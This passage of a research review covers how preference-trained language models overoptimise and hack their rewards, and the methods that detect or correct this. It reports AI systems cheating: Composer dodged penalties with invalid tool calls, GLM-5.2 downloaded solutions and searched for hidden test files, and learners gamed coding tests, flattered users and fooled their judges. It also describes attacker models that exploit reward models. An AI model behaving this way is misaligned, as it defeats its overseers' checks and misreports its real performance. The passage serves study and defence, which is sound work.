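The third explanation was the form of the loss, which compares two answers. The researchers replaced it with one that only makes the better answer more likely. The gap remained on two of three datasets but disappeared on Chat Arena. With this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so variety may explain the gap here after all. The fourth explanation was the learner's size, but the gap narrowed only slowly as learners got larger, even at 11 billion parameters.

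The last explanation was that offline learners are worse at telling good answers from bad. A learner trained on preferences can also act as a classifier, by picking whichever answer has gained more log-probability since the start of training. The offline learners classified 60–70% of the pairs in the fixed dataset correctly, and the online learners only about 50% or slightly less, yet the online learners wrote better answers. Among the offline learners, too, the better classifiers did not tend to write better answers.

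This is possible because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to a tenth, the difference is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6, so the loss falls and the learner classifies the pair correctly. But the learner is less likely to write either answer, and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. Tang and colleagues saw the probability of preferred answers fall in every kind of training, with the sharpest fall in offline training.

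In online training, a bad answer that becomes more likely soon appears in the learner's samples, and the judge can mark it down. This probably accounts for much of the advantage, and it works with an unchanging judge as long as the judge recognises the answer as bad. The frozen preference model became less accurate during the online runs as the learner moved away from the original pairs, which may partly explain why these learners overoptimised.

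### Updating the judge as well

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) separated the benefit of new answers from the benefit of a new judge. They used four artificial tasks with a known true reward, such as writing a short text with many different nouns or solving an arithmetic expression step by step.

The first comparison used a frozen judge, a reward model fitted to 50,000 labelled pairs. It scored one learner's new answers, while a second learner trained directly on the same pairs. The learner trained on new answers did better on all four tasks. On the noun task, its average true reward was 33.2, compared with 12.0 for the learner trained on the fixed pairs. On arithmetic, where a perfect score is 0, the averages were −3.5 and −17.1 respectively.

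The frozen reward model grew less accurate as training went on in most of the tasks. The researchers sampled pairs from the current learner and checked how often the reward model agreed with the true reward. At some points, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

A judge that is right 70% of the time gives 40 more correct labels than wrong ones in every hundred, so on balance it pushes the learner in the right direction. At 50%, correct and wrong labels cancel out. This holds only if the errors are random, because a consistent bias doesn't cancel out.

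Their own method, D2PO, updates the reward model during training. The reward model labels most of the learner's new pairs. At regular intervals, the researchers get true labels for a small batch, usually the pairs the reward model is least certain about, and use them to update both the reward model and the learner. These runs used 2,600 to 5,600 true labels in total. The updated reward model stayed more accurate than chance and sometimes improved, even though it had far fewer labels than the frozen one.

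A judge's accuracy may fall because the judge is out of date, or because the learner's answers become more alike and harder to rank as it improves. Singhal and colleagues compared the updated reward model with its original version during the same training runs. The original was often less accurate, so harder pairs can't be the whole explanation.

The practical benefit is less certain. In one artificial task, D2PO needed 100 new labels to reach a level that took 300 when the labels trained only the learner, but the advantage was unclear in arithmetic. In a more realistic chat setting, updating improved the reward model's accuracy less. Results were mixed on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chat answers. When GPT-4 supplied the true labels, D2PO won 8.3% of comparisons, while the alternative without an updated reward model won 6.4%. When a strong reward model supplied them,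 D2PO won 6.3% and the alternative won 10.4%. The learners in the artificial tasks also had only 125 million parameters in three tasks and 1.3 billion in arithmetic. A large general-purpose judge might stay accurate for longer.

### Changing what the judge looks for

Some developers still freeze the judge on purpose. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the initial learner as the judge to keep feedback consistent throughout training. A learner may still exploit a stronger judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an 8-billion-parameter learner trained for long enough found patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. High marks from a stronger judge are therefore weak evidence that a learner isn't reward hacking.

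Recent methods often keep the judge's weights fixed and change its instructions, which are written as a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. For a question about detecting carbon dioxide, for example, one criterion might be that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. The judge checks each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

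In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add grading criteria at every training step. For each prompt, one language model compares eight answers from the current learner with eight from an earlier version, then writes new criteria for important differences that the human-written rubric misses. A second model grades the learner's answers on both the old and the new criteria. Neither model's weights change. The new criteria are meant to catch faults that are hard to foresee, such as self-praise that sways the judge.

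In tests with a 7-billion-parameter learner, the new criteria raised the win rate from 46.4% to 55.0% on AlpacaEval and from 52.4% to 56.5% on Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts. Correcting for answer length shrank the AlpacaEval gain to 2.4 points, so much of it may have come from longer answers.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learner's update can be from the ideal one. The bound shrinks as the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric falls. The proof assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly, and it does not protect against new criteria that are wrong.

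In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) later reran the method on medical questions and got less favourable results. Their 4-billion-parameter learner earned 8% of the available points, compared with 28% under fixed rubrics. An 8-billion-parameter learner earned about 38% either way. They ran each experiment only once, so the smaller learner's result could be a fluke, but the method doesn't help everywhere.

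### Training the model that writes the criteria

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) goes further and retrains the rubric writer on the learner's current answers. The rubric writer takes a set of answers to the same prompt and produces criteria that should distinguish them. A frozen model then checks each answer against those criteria.

The researchers reward the rubric writer partly for criteria that separate the answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion scores v(1 − v), and this part of the reward is the weighted average of those scores across the rubric. A criterion scores 0.25 if half the answers meet it and 0 if they all do. Since the learner can't learn from a criterion that every answer meets, this keeps the rubric useful as the learner improves.

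But criteria can separate answers without ranking them correctly. If half the answers are honest, "is honest" and "is dishonest" earn the same reward for separating them. The researchers therefore also reward the writer when its criteria correctly rank another set of answers whose order is already known.

Their most direct test of a changing judge began with a learner already trained under one version of the rubric writer. They continued its training with either the same version or one updated on the learner's new answers. The updated writer led to larger gains on all four writing benchmarks, but it had also had more training, which could have helped regardless of whose answers it saw. When the researchers gave the writer extra training on the original learner's answers instead, its judging improved less and sometimes got worse. They didn't train a learner under that version, which would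 have been the ideal control.

The results also show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to its value as a trainer. On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, a frozen 70-billion-parameter reward model ranked answers correctly 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the trained 8-billion-parameter rubric writer. Yet the learner trained with the rubric writer won 67% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while the one trained with the reward model won 35%, down from 38.5% before training.

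Tencent now uses a model trained this way to answer all AI queries in WeChat Search, which receives tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous model, it increased total searches, time spent and positive user reactions. These measure engagement, which flattering or padded answers might also increase.

### Does the outside check matter?

Removing the ranked answers from DynamicRubric's training lowered the rubric writer's average accuracy only slightly, from 58.1% to 56.9%. A language model has probably already learned that honesty is better than dishonesty, so it rarely writes criteria that favor the worse answer. But this test measured only the rubric writer, and the effect on a learner trained under it matters more.

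Ding and colleagues tested this by updating the learner and the rubric writer together at every step. They rewarded the writer for rubrics that distinguished between answers, covered varied criteria and helped the learner revise its work. In the main version, they also rewarded it for rubrics that resembled reference rubrics, which they used to check that the revisions were improvements. A second version had no reference rubrics. All the learners trained on medical questions from HealthBench, and the results below are for the 4-billion-parameter model.

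| Trainer | HealthBench (% of points) | RaR-Medicine (% of points) | MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | FollowBench (% fully correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Frozen reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| Adaptive, no reference rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |
| Adaptive, with reference rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |

RaR-Medicine is a separate set of medical questions, MT-Bench tests general conversation, and FollowBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. Without reference rubrics, the adaptive trainer produced most of the gain on HealthBench but made the learner worse on the other three tests. Anyone who looked only at HealthBench would have concluded that the reference rubrics hardly mattered.

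Frozen reference rubrics also made the learner worse on those three tests, so an outside source of criteria alone was not enough. Only the combination of adaptation and reference rubrics improved all four scores. A frozen rubric writer did better than the reference rubrics but worse than the full method, so adapting accounted for only part of the gain. The same frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the answers in both training and testing, so the learner could have raised its scores partly by exploiting that judge.

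All three rubric methods share this limitation because the criteria change, but a frozen model still judges whether an answer meets them. If the learner invents convincing sources, a new criterion that requires evidence will help only if the judge can detect that the sources are fake. Otherwise, the new criterion may reward the learner for inventing more.

Other recent work updates the scorer. *ARCO* (2026) trains an agent and the model that scores its steps on the same attempts at a task. For the first few epochs (passes through the training data), the agent's reward depends only on the outcome of the task, so the scoring model can train before its scores affect the reward. A KL penalty then keeps the scoring model close to its original version. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, for most of the scoring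 and gives it written feedback from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus acts as the expert, so Haiku can inherit its mistakes.

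## Penalties written and updated during training

New instructions can correct both judges and reward models. In Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues kept a frozen reward model as the main source of scores and had a language model write penalties for the reward model's mistakes while the learner trained. They built the method for tasks like counselling and fiction, where no program can check an answer and nobody can write down everything that makes one good. A reward model fitted to people's choices may capture qualities that they would struggle to put into a rubric. The penalties target the habits it also captures that merely happened to accompany good answers.

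### How penalties enter and leave

At each training step, the learner writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, Dynalize updates its list of penalties in the background:

1. A large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees their scores and which answers beat the average for their prompt.
2. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A habit must show up under at least two prompts, and the list grows by at most one penalty at a time.
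3. A second check discards the new penalty if the list already covers that habit.

A smaller model, the judge, checks every answer against the whole list. The learner's reward is then:

r(x, y) − λ × (h₁(x, y) + h₂(x, y) + …)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. Each h is 1 if the answer shows that habit and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is 0.5. One penalty therefore cancels a half-point lead, which should win 62% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. Four penalties cancel a two-point lead, which should win 88%.

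Dynalize retires a penalty when no sampled answer in a step triggers it. This keeps the list short but discards old corrections, which caused the endless cycle in the worked example. In the creative writing run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and again at step 45, so Dynalize must have retired it in between, and the habit came back. Dynalize can recover from this because GLM 5.2 can write the same penalty again.

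A penalty also has to be added while the learner still sometimes avoids the habit it targets, because the training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares each reply's reward with the average for the same prompt. Suppose 10 of 16 replies open with "Okay" and a penalty lowers the reward of each by 0.5. The average falls by 0.31, so those ten rewards drop by 0.19 relative to the average and the other six rise by 0.31. If all 16 replies opened with "Okay", every reward and the average would fall by 0.5, and the penalty would have no effect.

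### Results in counselling and fiction

The learner had 35 billion parameters, compared with 410 million in the four-round experiment, and trained for 200 steps on each task. For counselling, it wrote the next reply in conversations from a private set of 10,000 samples, and the reward model was fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. Baldo and colleagues measured true quality with MindEval, in which one language model plays 50 different patients and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. For fiction, they used 12,414 public story prompts and a public reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The independent test was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which a language model grades 96 stories to give a score out of 100.

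| | Counselling, frozen | Counselling, penalties | Writing, frozen | Writing, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Both learners overoptimised against the frozen reward model, and their test scores peaked and then fell. The learners with penalties received lower scores from the reward model but did better on the tests.

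The penalties reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Between the best checkpoint and step 200, the counselling score fell by 0.12 with penalties and 0.32 without, and the writing score fell by 1.6 with penalties and 4.1 without. Stopping the frozen run at its best checkpoint would take less compute and would shrink the late lead of the penalties from 0.45 to 0.15 in counselling and from 4.8 to 1.9 in writing. But a developer would need an outside test to identify that checkpoint, and Dynalize doesn't need one during training.

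One of MindEval's five criteria is whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases and templates, which is close to what the penalties target. Scores on that criterion rose the most, by 1.14 points. Scores on the other four rose by an average of 0.29, and clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and graded both tests, so the results could partly reflect its own preferences. The researchers had two other language models rate the same counselling conversations and found leads of 0.46 and 0.64. They report no such check for writing, and no clinicians rated the counselling. Each comparison also uses only one pair of runs.

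Four of the five authors work at Sword Health, and three of those four helped create MindEval. Outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment, because the conversations and the reward model are private.

### Habits learned under the frozen reward model

Over the frozen run of counselling training, the share of the learner's replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A single such reply is harmless, and the reward model scores one reply at a time, so its scores can't reflect that most replies begin the same way. In fiction, the learner settled on one theme whatever the prompt, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic".

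Habits also spread into the reasoning the model writes before its answer, although the reward model never scored that reasoning. On fiction prompts, the share of reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum they came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Since the answer follows from the reasoning, training that strengthens an answer can also strengthen the reasoning behind it. The penalties covered only the answers, which avoids the risk of teaching a model to disguise its reasoning.

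Some of the 20 habits on the counselling list are more serious than verbal tics. The first penalty, from step 5, was for crediting patients with insights they had not expressed. In one test conversation, a patient mentioned meeting their wife for ice cream after her dental appointment. The learner from the frozen run asked, "What was she like on that first date?" and then offered to change the subject. The learner trained with penalties asked whether the couple had gone somewhere special or just been spontaneous.

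On conversations outside the training data, over 90% of replies from the frozen run showed at least one listed habit. Replies from that run averaged more than four listed habits each, nearly three times as many as at the start of training, while replies from the learner with penalties averaged fewer than two. But this comparison favours Dynalize, because its learner had trained against exactly those 20 habits. It also doesn't measure habits that GLM 5.2 did not identify.

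The problem persisted even when the reward model had the information to detect repetition. In another experiment, the learner wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one with the earlier replies as context. Without penalties, test scores still rose and then fell, and Dynalize found some of the same habits.

Dynalize also acts only after a habit has appeared, so it is adaptive but not strategic. For example, replies opening with "Okay" spread just as they had in the frozen run until a penalty explicitly covered them.

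The quality of the corrections is limited by the quality of the model that writes them. Despite the check for duplicates, five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of how a technique or symptom works, so one explanation could incur several penalties. If psychologists value such explanations, GLM 5.2's penalties worked against the expert preferences that the reward model had learned.

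### Why one repair was not enough

A list of exploits, with examples of each, seems ideal for fixing the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues used replies from the training run to build about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the listed exploits and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected reply answered the same prompt and showed at least one exploit. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model.

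The new reward model was barely more accurate on the test set than the old one (78.61% versus 78.48%). When a learner trained against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Running Dynalize with it produced 15 penalties, which the researchers describe as mostly different from the first set.

One of the new exploits was closing a conversation with a reply as short as "Night." Many of the original penalties were for long-winded replies, so the corrective pairs probably favoured short ones, and the new reward model came to overrate them. Other exploits, including asking several questions at once and repeating the patient's words back to them, appear on both lists, so the repair did not fully remove the old weaknesses.

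This is consistent with the improvement that Wolf and colleagues found over four rounds. One repair can correct only the exploits that the learner has already found, and the learner then moves on to others, as it did from padding to flattery in the worked example. Further rounds can correct those too. Dynalize similarly makes 20 small corrections in 200 steps, without restarting either the reward model or the learner.

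The labels also came from different sources. In the four-round experiment, the gold model supplied correct labels every time. The corrective pairs contained no new human judgements. Language models identified the bad habits, and the old reward model selected the good replies from the rest. Any mistakes the reward model made outside the listed habits would have carried over into the new data. The researchers retrained only once on such pairs, so their results don't show whether more rounds would have helped.

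### Evolving rubrics against fixed ones

A criterion that every answer meets affects training as little as a penalty on a habit that every answer shares, so several other recent methods also rewrite their criteria as the learner improves.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and write reports with citations. Each question has permanent grading criteria, most of which a language model wrote after a web search. At every training step, GPT-4.1 compares the learner's latest answers and adds criteria that reward new strengths and penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. With only the permanent criteria, average test scores were up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on.

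Shao and colleagues drop any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, including a penalty that every answer triggers. Dynalize keeps such a penalty, so it can take effect as soon as one answer avoids the penalized habit.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes smaller changes, replacing a criterion only when all eight of the learner's current answers earn full marks on it and leaving the rest of the rubric alone. In one case, all eight video scripts for a request contained every element the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues, and the same scripts scored anywhere from zero to full marks on it.

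The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter learner to write video scripts, using four random seeds, and tested it on 596 new requests. GPT-5.4 graded the scripts on 12 fixed criteria, with a top score of 100. The comparison included the *DR Tulu* method and an earlier method, MPO, both adapted by the researchers to this task.

| Method | Fixed rubric | Evolving rubric |
|---|---|---|
| RARE, a rubric for each request, new criteria target flaws | 71.98 | 75.80 |
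| RARE, a rubric for each request, new criteria target good qualities | 71.98 | 73.96 |
| *DR Tulu* method, a rubric for each request | 71.98 | 70.37 |
| RARE, one shared rubric | 72.81 | 73.89 |
| MPO, one shared rubric | 72.81 | 71.61 |

The learner scored 63.66 before training, so most of the improvement came from having a rubric at all. Two of the evolving methods did worse than the fixed rubrics, which matches Ding and colleagues' mixed results on medical questions. The adapted *DR Tulu* method had no web search, though, so this did not test it at its best.

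Criteria aimed at flaws separated previously tied answers in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for criteria aimed at good qualities. This gives some support to Dynalize's use of penalties alone. A flaw that the learner has just produced is likely to distinguish its current answers from one another, and penalising it leaves the learner free to fix it in any way that works.

The learner could also slip back on a criterion after it is replaced. Tian and colleagues checked scripts from later in training and found that they still largely met the earlier requirements, although training lasted only two passes through the data. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the test, but human raters agreed with its verdict, though they were computer science students rather than screenwriters. In 60 blind comparisons, they preferred the learner trained with flaw-based criteria 38 times and the one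 with fixed criteria 13 times.

Who writes the first rubric may matter as much as whether it evolves. On a medical task in *EvoRubric* (2026), the learner scored 38.89 with fixed criteria from a language model and 41.83 with fixed criteria from experts. Letting the experts' rubric evolve raised the score by a similar amount, to 44.64.

Changing the criteria also makes training scores harder to interpret. The average reward can fall because a penalty was added, or rise because a criterion was made easier, even if the quality of the answers hasn't changed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, suggests keeping broad criteria such as factuality and safety fixed while more detailed ones change.

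### Corrections in production

Companies have made similar corrections to models already in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. The company turns reactions to the current version into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious faults before release. A full cycle takes about five hours.

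Composer found two ways around the reward. It calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Discarding an example neither reinforces nor discourages the behaviour in it. But penalties made other failed attempts at hard tasks less likely, so invalid calls probably became a larger share of Composer's attempts at those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

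The second exploit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. The engineers could not simply penalise questions, since some requests are ambiguous.

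Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when the model fails to help them. That is probably true of refusals and broken calls. The argument is weaker for hidden bugs, because most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit and a bug may take much longer to surface. The company gives no figures for how well either correction worked.

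Some developers intervene during training without changing the reward. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2, the model that later wrote Dynalize's penalties, cheated during training by downloading solutions from GitHub and searching for hidden test files. Zhipu added a filter that flags suspicious actions and a language model that judges their intent. The system blocks only the cheating action and returns a dummy result, and the training run continues.

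Finding the faulty reward can take much longer than fixing it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit much like "galactic". After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, but this looked harmless and no test score fell. Months later, OpenAI found that a reward for the optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

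The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of the creatures grew at nearly the same relative rate when the instructions were absent. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's answers as training examples reinforced the habit. It removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model also tended to mention goblins, so OpenAI had to suppress the habit with a written instruction in Codex, its coding tool.

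## Adding an attacker to training

Dynalize and OpenAI both corrected bad habits after they had appeared. Developers can look for faults earlier by training an attacker, a model rewarded for making another model fail. An attacker aimed at the trainer looks for bad answers that the reward model scores highly, and developers use these to correct the scoring rule. An attacker aimed at the learner looks for prompts that make it misbehave. Developers add those prompts to the learner's training and can leave the scoring rule unchanged.

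### Attacking the reward model before training

An attacker can only find overrated answers if it has some idea of what answers are really worth. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model as a rough stand-in for the truth. Their attacker is a language model that earns:

target's score − λ × second model's score

provided that the target scores the answer above the starting model's average for that prompt. Both scores are in standard deviations from the mean, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ at 10, an answer that gets 1 from the target and −3 from the second model earns 31, while an answer that gets 3 and 2 earns −17. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

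This exposed faults in three leading reward models. One overrated answers that simply repeated the prompt, another overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. Human raters confirmed that the attacks worked in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they checked.

To harden a reward model, the researchers pair each successful attack with a better-than-average ordinary answer and label the ordinary answer as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, fit a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. No person labels the new pairs, because the researchers assume the attacker's answer is worse.

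The hardened reward model then stays frozen while the learner trains. In tests with 8-billion-parameter models, learners kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as they did under an ordinary reward model. Peak quality rose only slightly in the simulated experiments, so the method mostly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training. It also tripled the compute required, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

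This trainer is strategic first and frozen afterwards. In the worked example, a strategic trainer had to think of flattery before the learner produced any, and here the attacker does this. But the attacker predicts the learner's behaviour only roughly. When Bukharin and colleagues overtrained ordinary learners against the target, most of the answers were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting, and only about 8% counted as successful attacks. The attacker also can't find mistakes that both reward models share, so if both overrate flattery, it gets no reward for flattery.

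Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid the second reward model. Their method, PET, has a language model write several answers to a prompt and lets the reward model pick its favourite. Training then adjusts the reward model to minimise:

(favourite's score − reference answer's score) + β × error on the preference data

The bracketed part lowers the scores of the answers that the reward model currently scores highest. The other part keeps the reward model from marking down answers that people are known to prefer. On a summarisation task, the summaries that the adjusted reward model picked beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% for the original reward model's picks. Xu and his co-authors then froze the adjusted reward model and used it to train a learner without any KL penalty. The learner moved far from its starting point and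 still wrote good summaries.

### Making a reward model harder to fool

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use simpler attacks that need no trained attacker. They alter an answer by swapping letters, replacing words or inserting an unrelated sentence, and they penalise the reward model if the altered answer scores higher than the original.

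To test the result, they searched for edits that would make a rejected answer score higher than the preferred one, allowing up to 512 steps. Simple edits such as swapped letters succeeded against 93% of rejected answers under the ordinary reward model and 63% under one trained on several kinds of attack. Replacing words with plausible alternatives still worked 97% of the time against the attack-trained model, but it took an average of 83 steps, up from 49 with the ordinary model.

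Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against another. Across reward models and two kinds of search model, stronger training against small edits did not reliably help against inserted text, and sometimes made the models more vulnerable to it. However, training reward models on inserted sentences also made them more resistant to edits.

The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter learners against both reward models, and an AI judge compared the learners' answers to 1,774 prompts. When the learners were trained with the stronger of two KL penalties, the judge preferred the one from the moderately hardened reward model 46% of the time and the one from the ordinary reward model 40% of the time, and the rest were ties. With the weaker penalty, the figures were 46% and 43%. The gains are small but statistically significant.

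The learners under hardened reward models also drifted less per token, which Tamber and colleagues take as a sign of less reward hacking. But Xu and colleagues had good results from a learner that drifted a long way, so drift seems a poor measure on its own. Drift predicted quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments because every learner trained under the same kind of faulty reward model. A sounder reward model can make large drift safe, and it can also reduce drift by removing the false rewards that would have caused it.

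### An auditor that discounts exploits

Flattery is harder to detect than gibberish because it looks like a normal answer. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a detector for such exploits. The reward model stays frozen while two other models compete. The Hacker writes answers that the reward model scores highly, and the Auditor estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit, so it has to find exploits that are harder to detect.

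The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to a score, instead of the answer itself. These activations can hold information that the final score leaves out. In one test, the reward model gave genuine answers and exploits nearly the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor's average probability that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the first group and 0.21 for the second. The researchers also keep a store of old exploits that were hard for the Auditor to detect, which protects it from forgetting earlier corrections.

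Once this contest is over, they freeze the Auditor and train a new learner on:

reward model's score × A^γ

With γ at 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula works only with positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it towards zero.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "Gives in" is how often the learner abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, and "games tests" is how often it got code past visible tests without solving the problem.

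| Reward in training | Gives in (%) | Helpfulness | Games tests (%) | Passes hidden tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Reward model hardened with a second model | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary reward model with Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

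The hardened reward model in the third row was made with the method of Bukharin and colleagues. It reduced both problems, but much of each remained. This fits the method's known weakness, which is that two reward models fitted to the same data are likely to both reward flattery.

Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor outperforms the retrained reward model because it checks answers continuously, whereas retraining is a single repair. This explanation is not quite convincing, because the Auditor and the reward model are both frozen and together make one fixed scoring rule. More likely, the Auditor does better because it trained against a Hacker that kept trying to evade it, and because its task is simpler. It only has to spot bad answers, while the reward model also has to rank good ones.

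The other main finding is more relevant to learned values. Training a Hacker only to game coding tests raised the rate at which it gave in to users from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in its training rewarded that. Training it to be sycophantic raised test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The Hacker seems to have learned something broader than a trick for one task, such as a tendency to do whatever looks successful. Heavy training on one task could also have made it less likely to give correct answers in general. Testing a Hacker trained for the same time on honest coding would help to separate these explanations.

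Detection did not spread as far as the behaviour. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could recognise padding and vice versa, with a 75–77% chance of ranking a genuine answer above an exploit. When one of the two domains was code, the chance fell to 55–62%; guessing would give 50%. A developer who audits only conversations could therefore miss the coding exploit that is making the conversations worse.

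### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method first released in 2025 that trains a language model against its own attacks. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request to make it harder to handle. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A frozen judge, WildGuard, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

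Half of the 26,000 original requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker makes the harmful ones look innocent and the harmless ones look suspicious. The defender loses points if it gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the attacker gains what the defender loses. Refusing everything is therefore a losing strategy. The scoring rule stays fixed, but the training situations change as the attacker adjusts to the defender's latest weaknesses.

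The researchers prove that, in a simplified version of this game, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In this version, a safe answer scores 0 or more and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The defender could always switch to refusing, so its average score must be at least 0. If any prompt brought the score below that average, the attacker would switch to it, so every answer must score at least 0 and therefore be safe.

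The proof does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. A defender that refused every request would also satisfy the guarantee, so the experiments have to show whether the model remains useful.

The main comparison is with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The learners in the second and third rows also trained on 30,000 ordinary examples answered by the original model, to preserve general ability.

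| Training | Disguised harmful prompts that succeed (%) | Disguised harmless prompts answered (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks, with ordinary examples | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with ordinary examples | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
| Self-play alone | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |

Averaged over 11 safety benchmarks, self-play improved safety robustness by 17.33% over training on fixed attacks. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon did almost perfectly in training, but less of that performance carried over to new tests. Self-play alone gave the most protection in the table but a much lower score for general conversation. Self-play did not cause this drop, because training on fixed attacks without the ordinary examples lowered the score almost as much, to 22.5%.

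General ability held up less well in other models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 24.7% to 21.4% on AlpacaEval even with the ordinary examples. After self-play, a method that plans an attack over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 66% of the time, down from 76%.

WildGuard was the judge in training and in some of the tests, so the learner might have learned to score well with it without becoming safer. But results also improved on tests scored by other judges, and most safety scores rose when the learner was trained with a different judge and tested with WildGuard. These are good reasons to think the gains are real, although different judges can make the same mistakes.

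### Static and co-evolving attackers

An attacker that trains against a frozen defender can keep using whatever works. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, such an attacker used one tactic for 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The self-play attacks were also more novel, with an average perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is under the original model) of 24.7, compared with 8.6 for attacks developed against the frozen defender.

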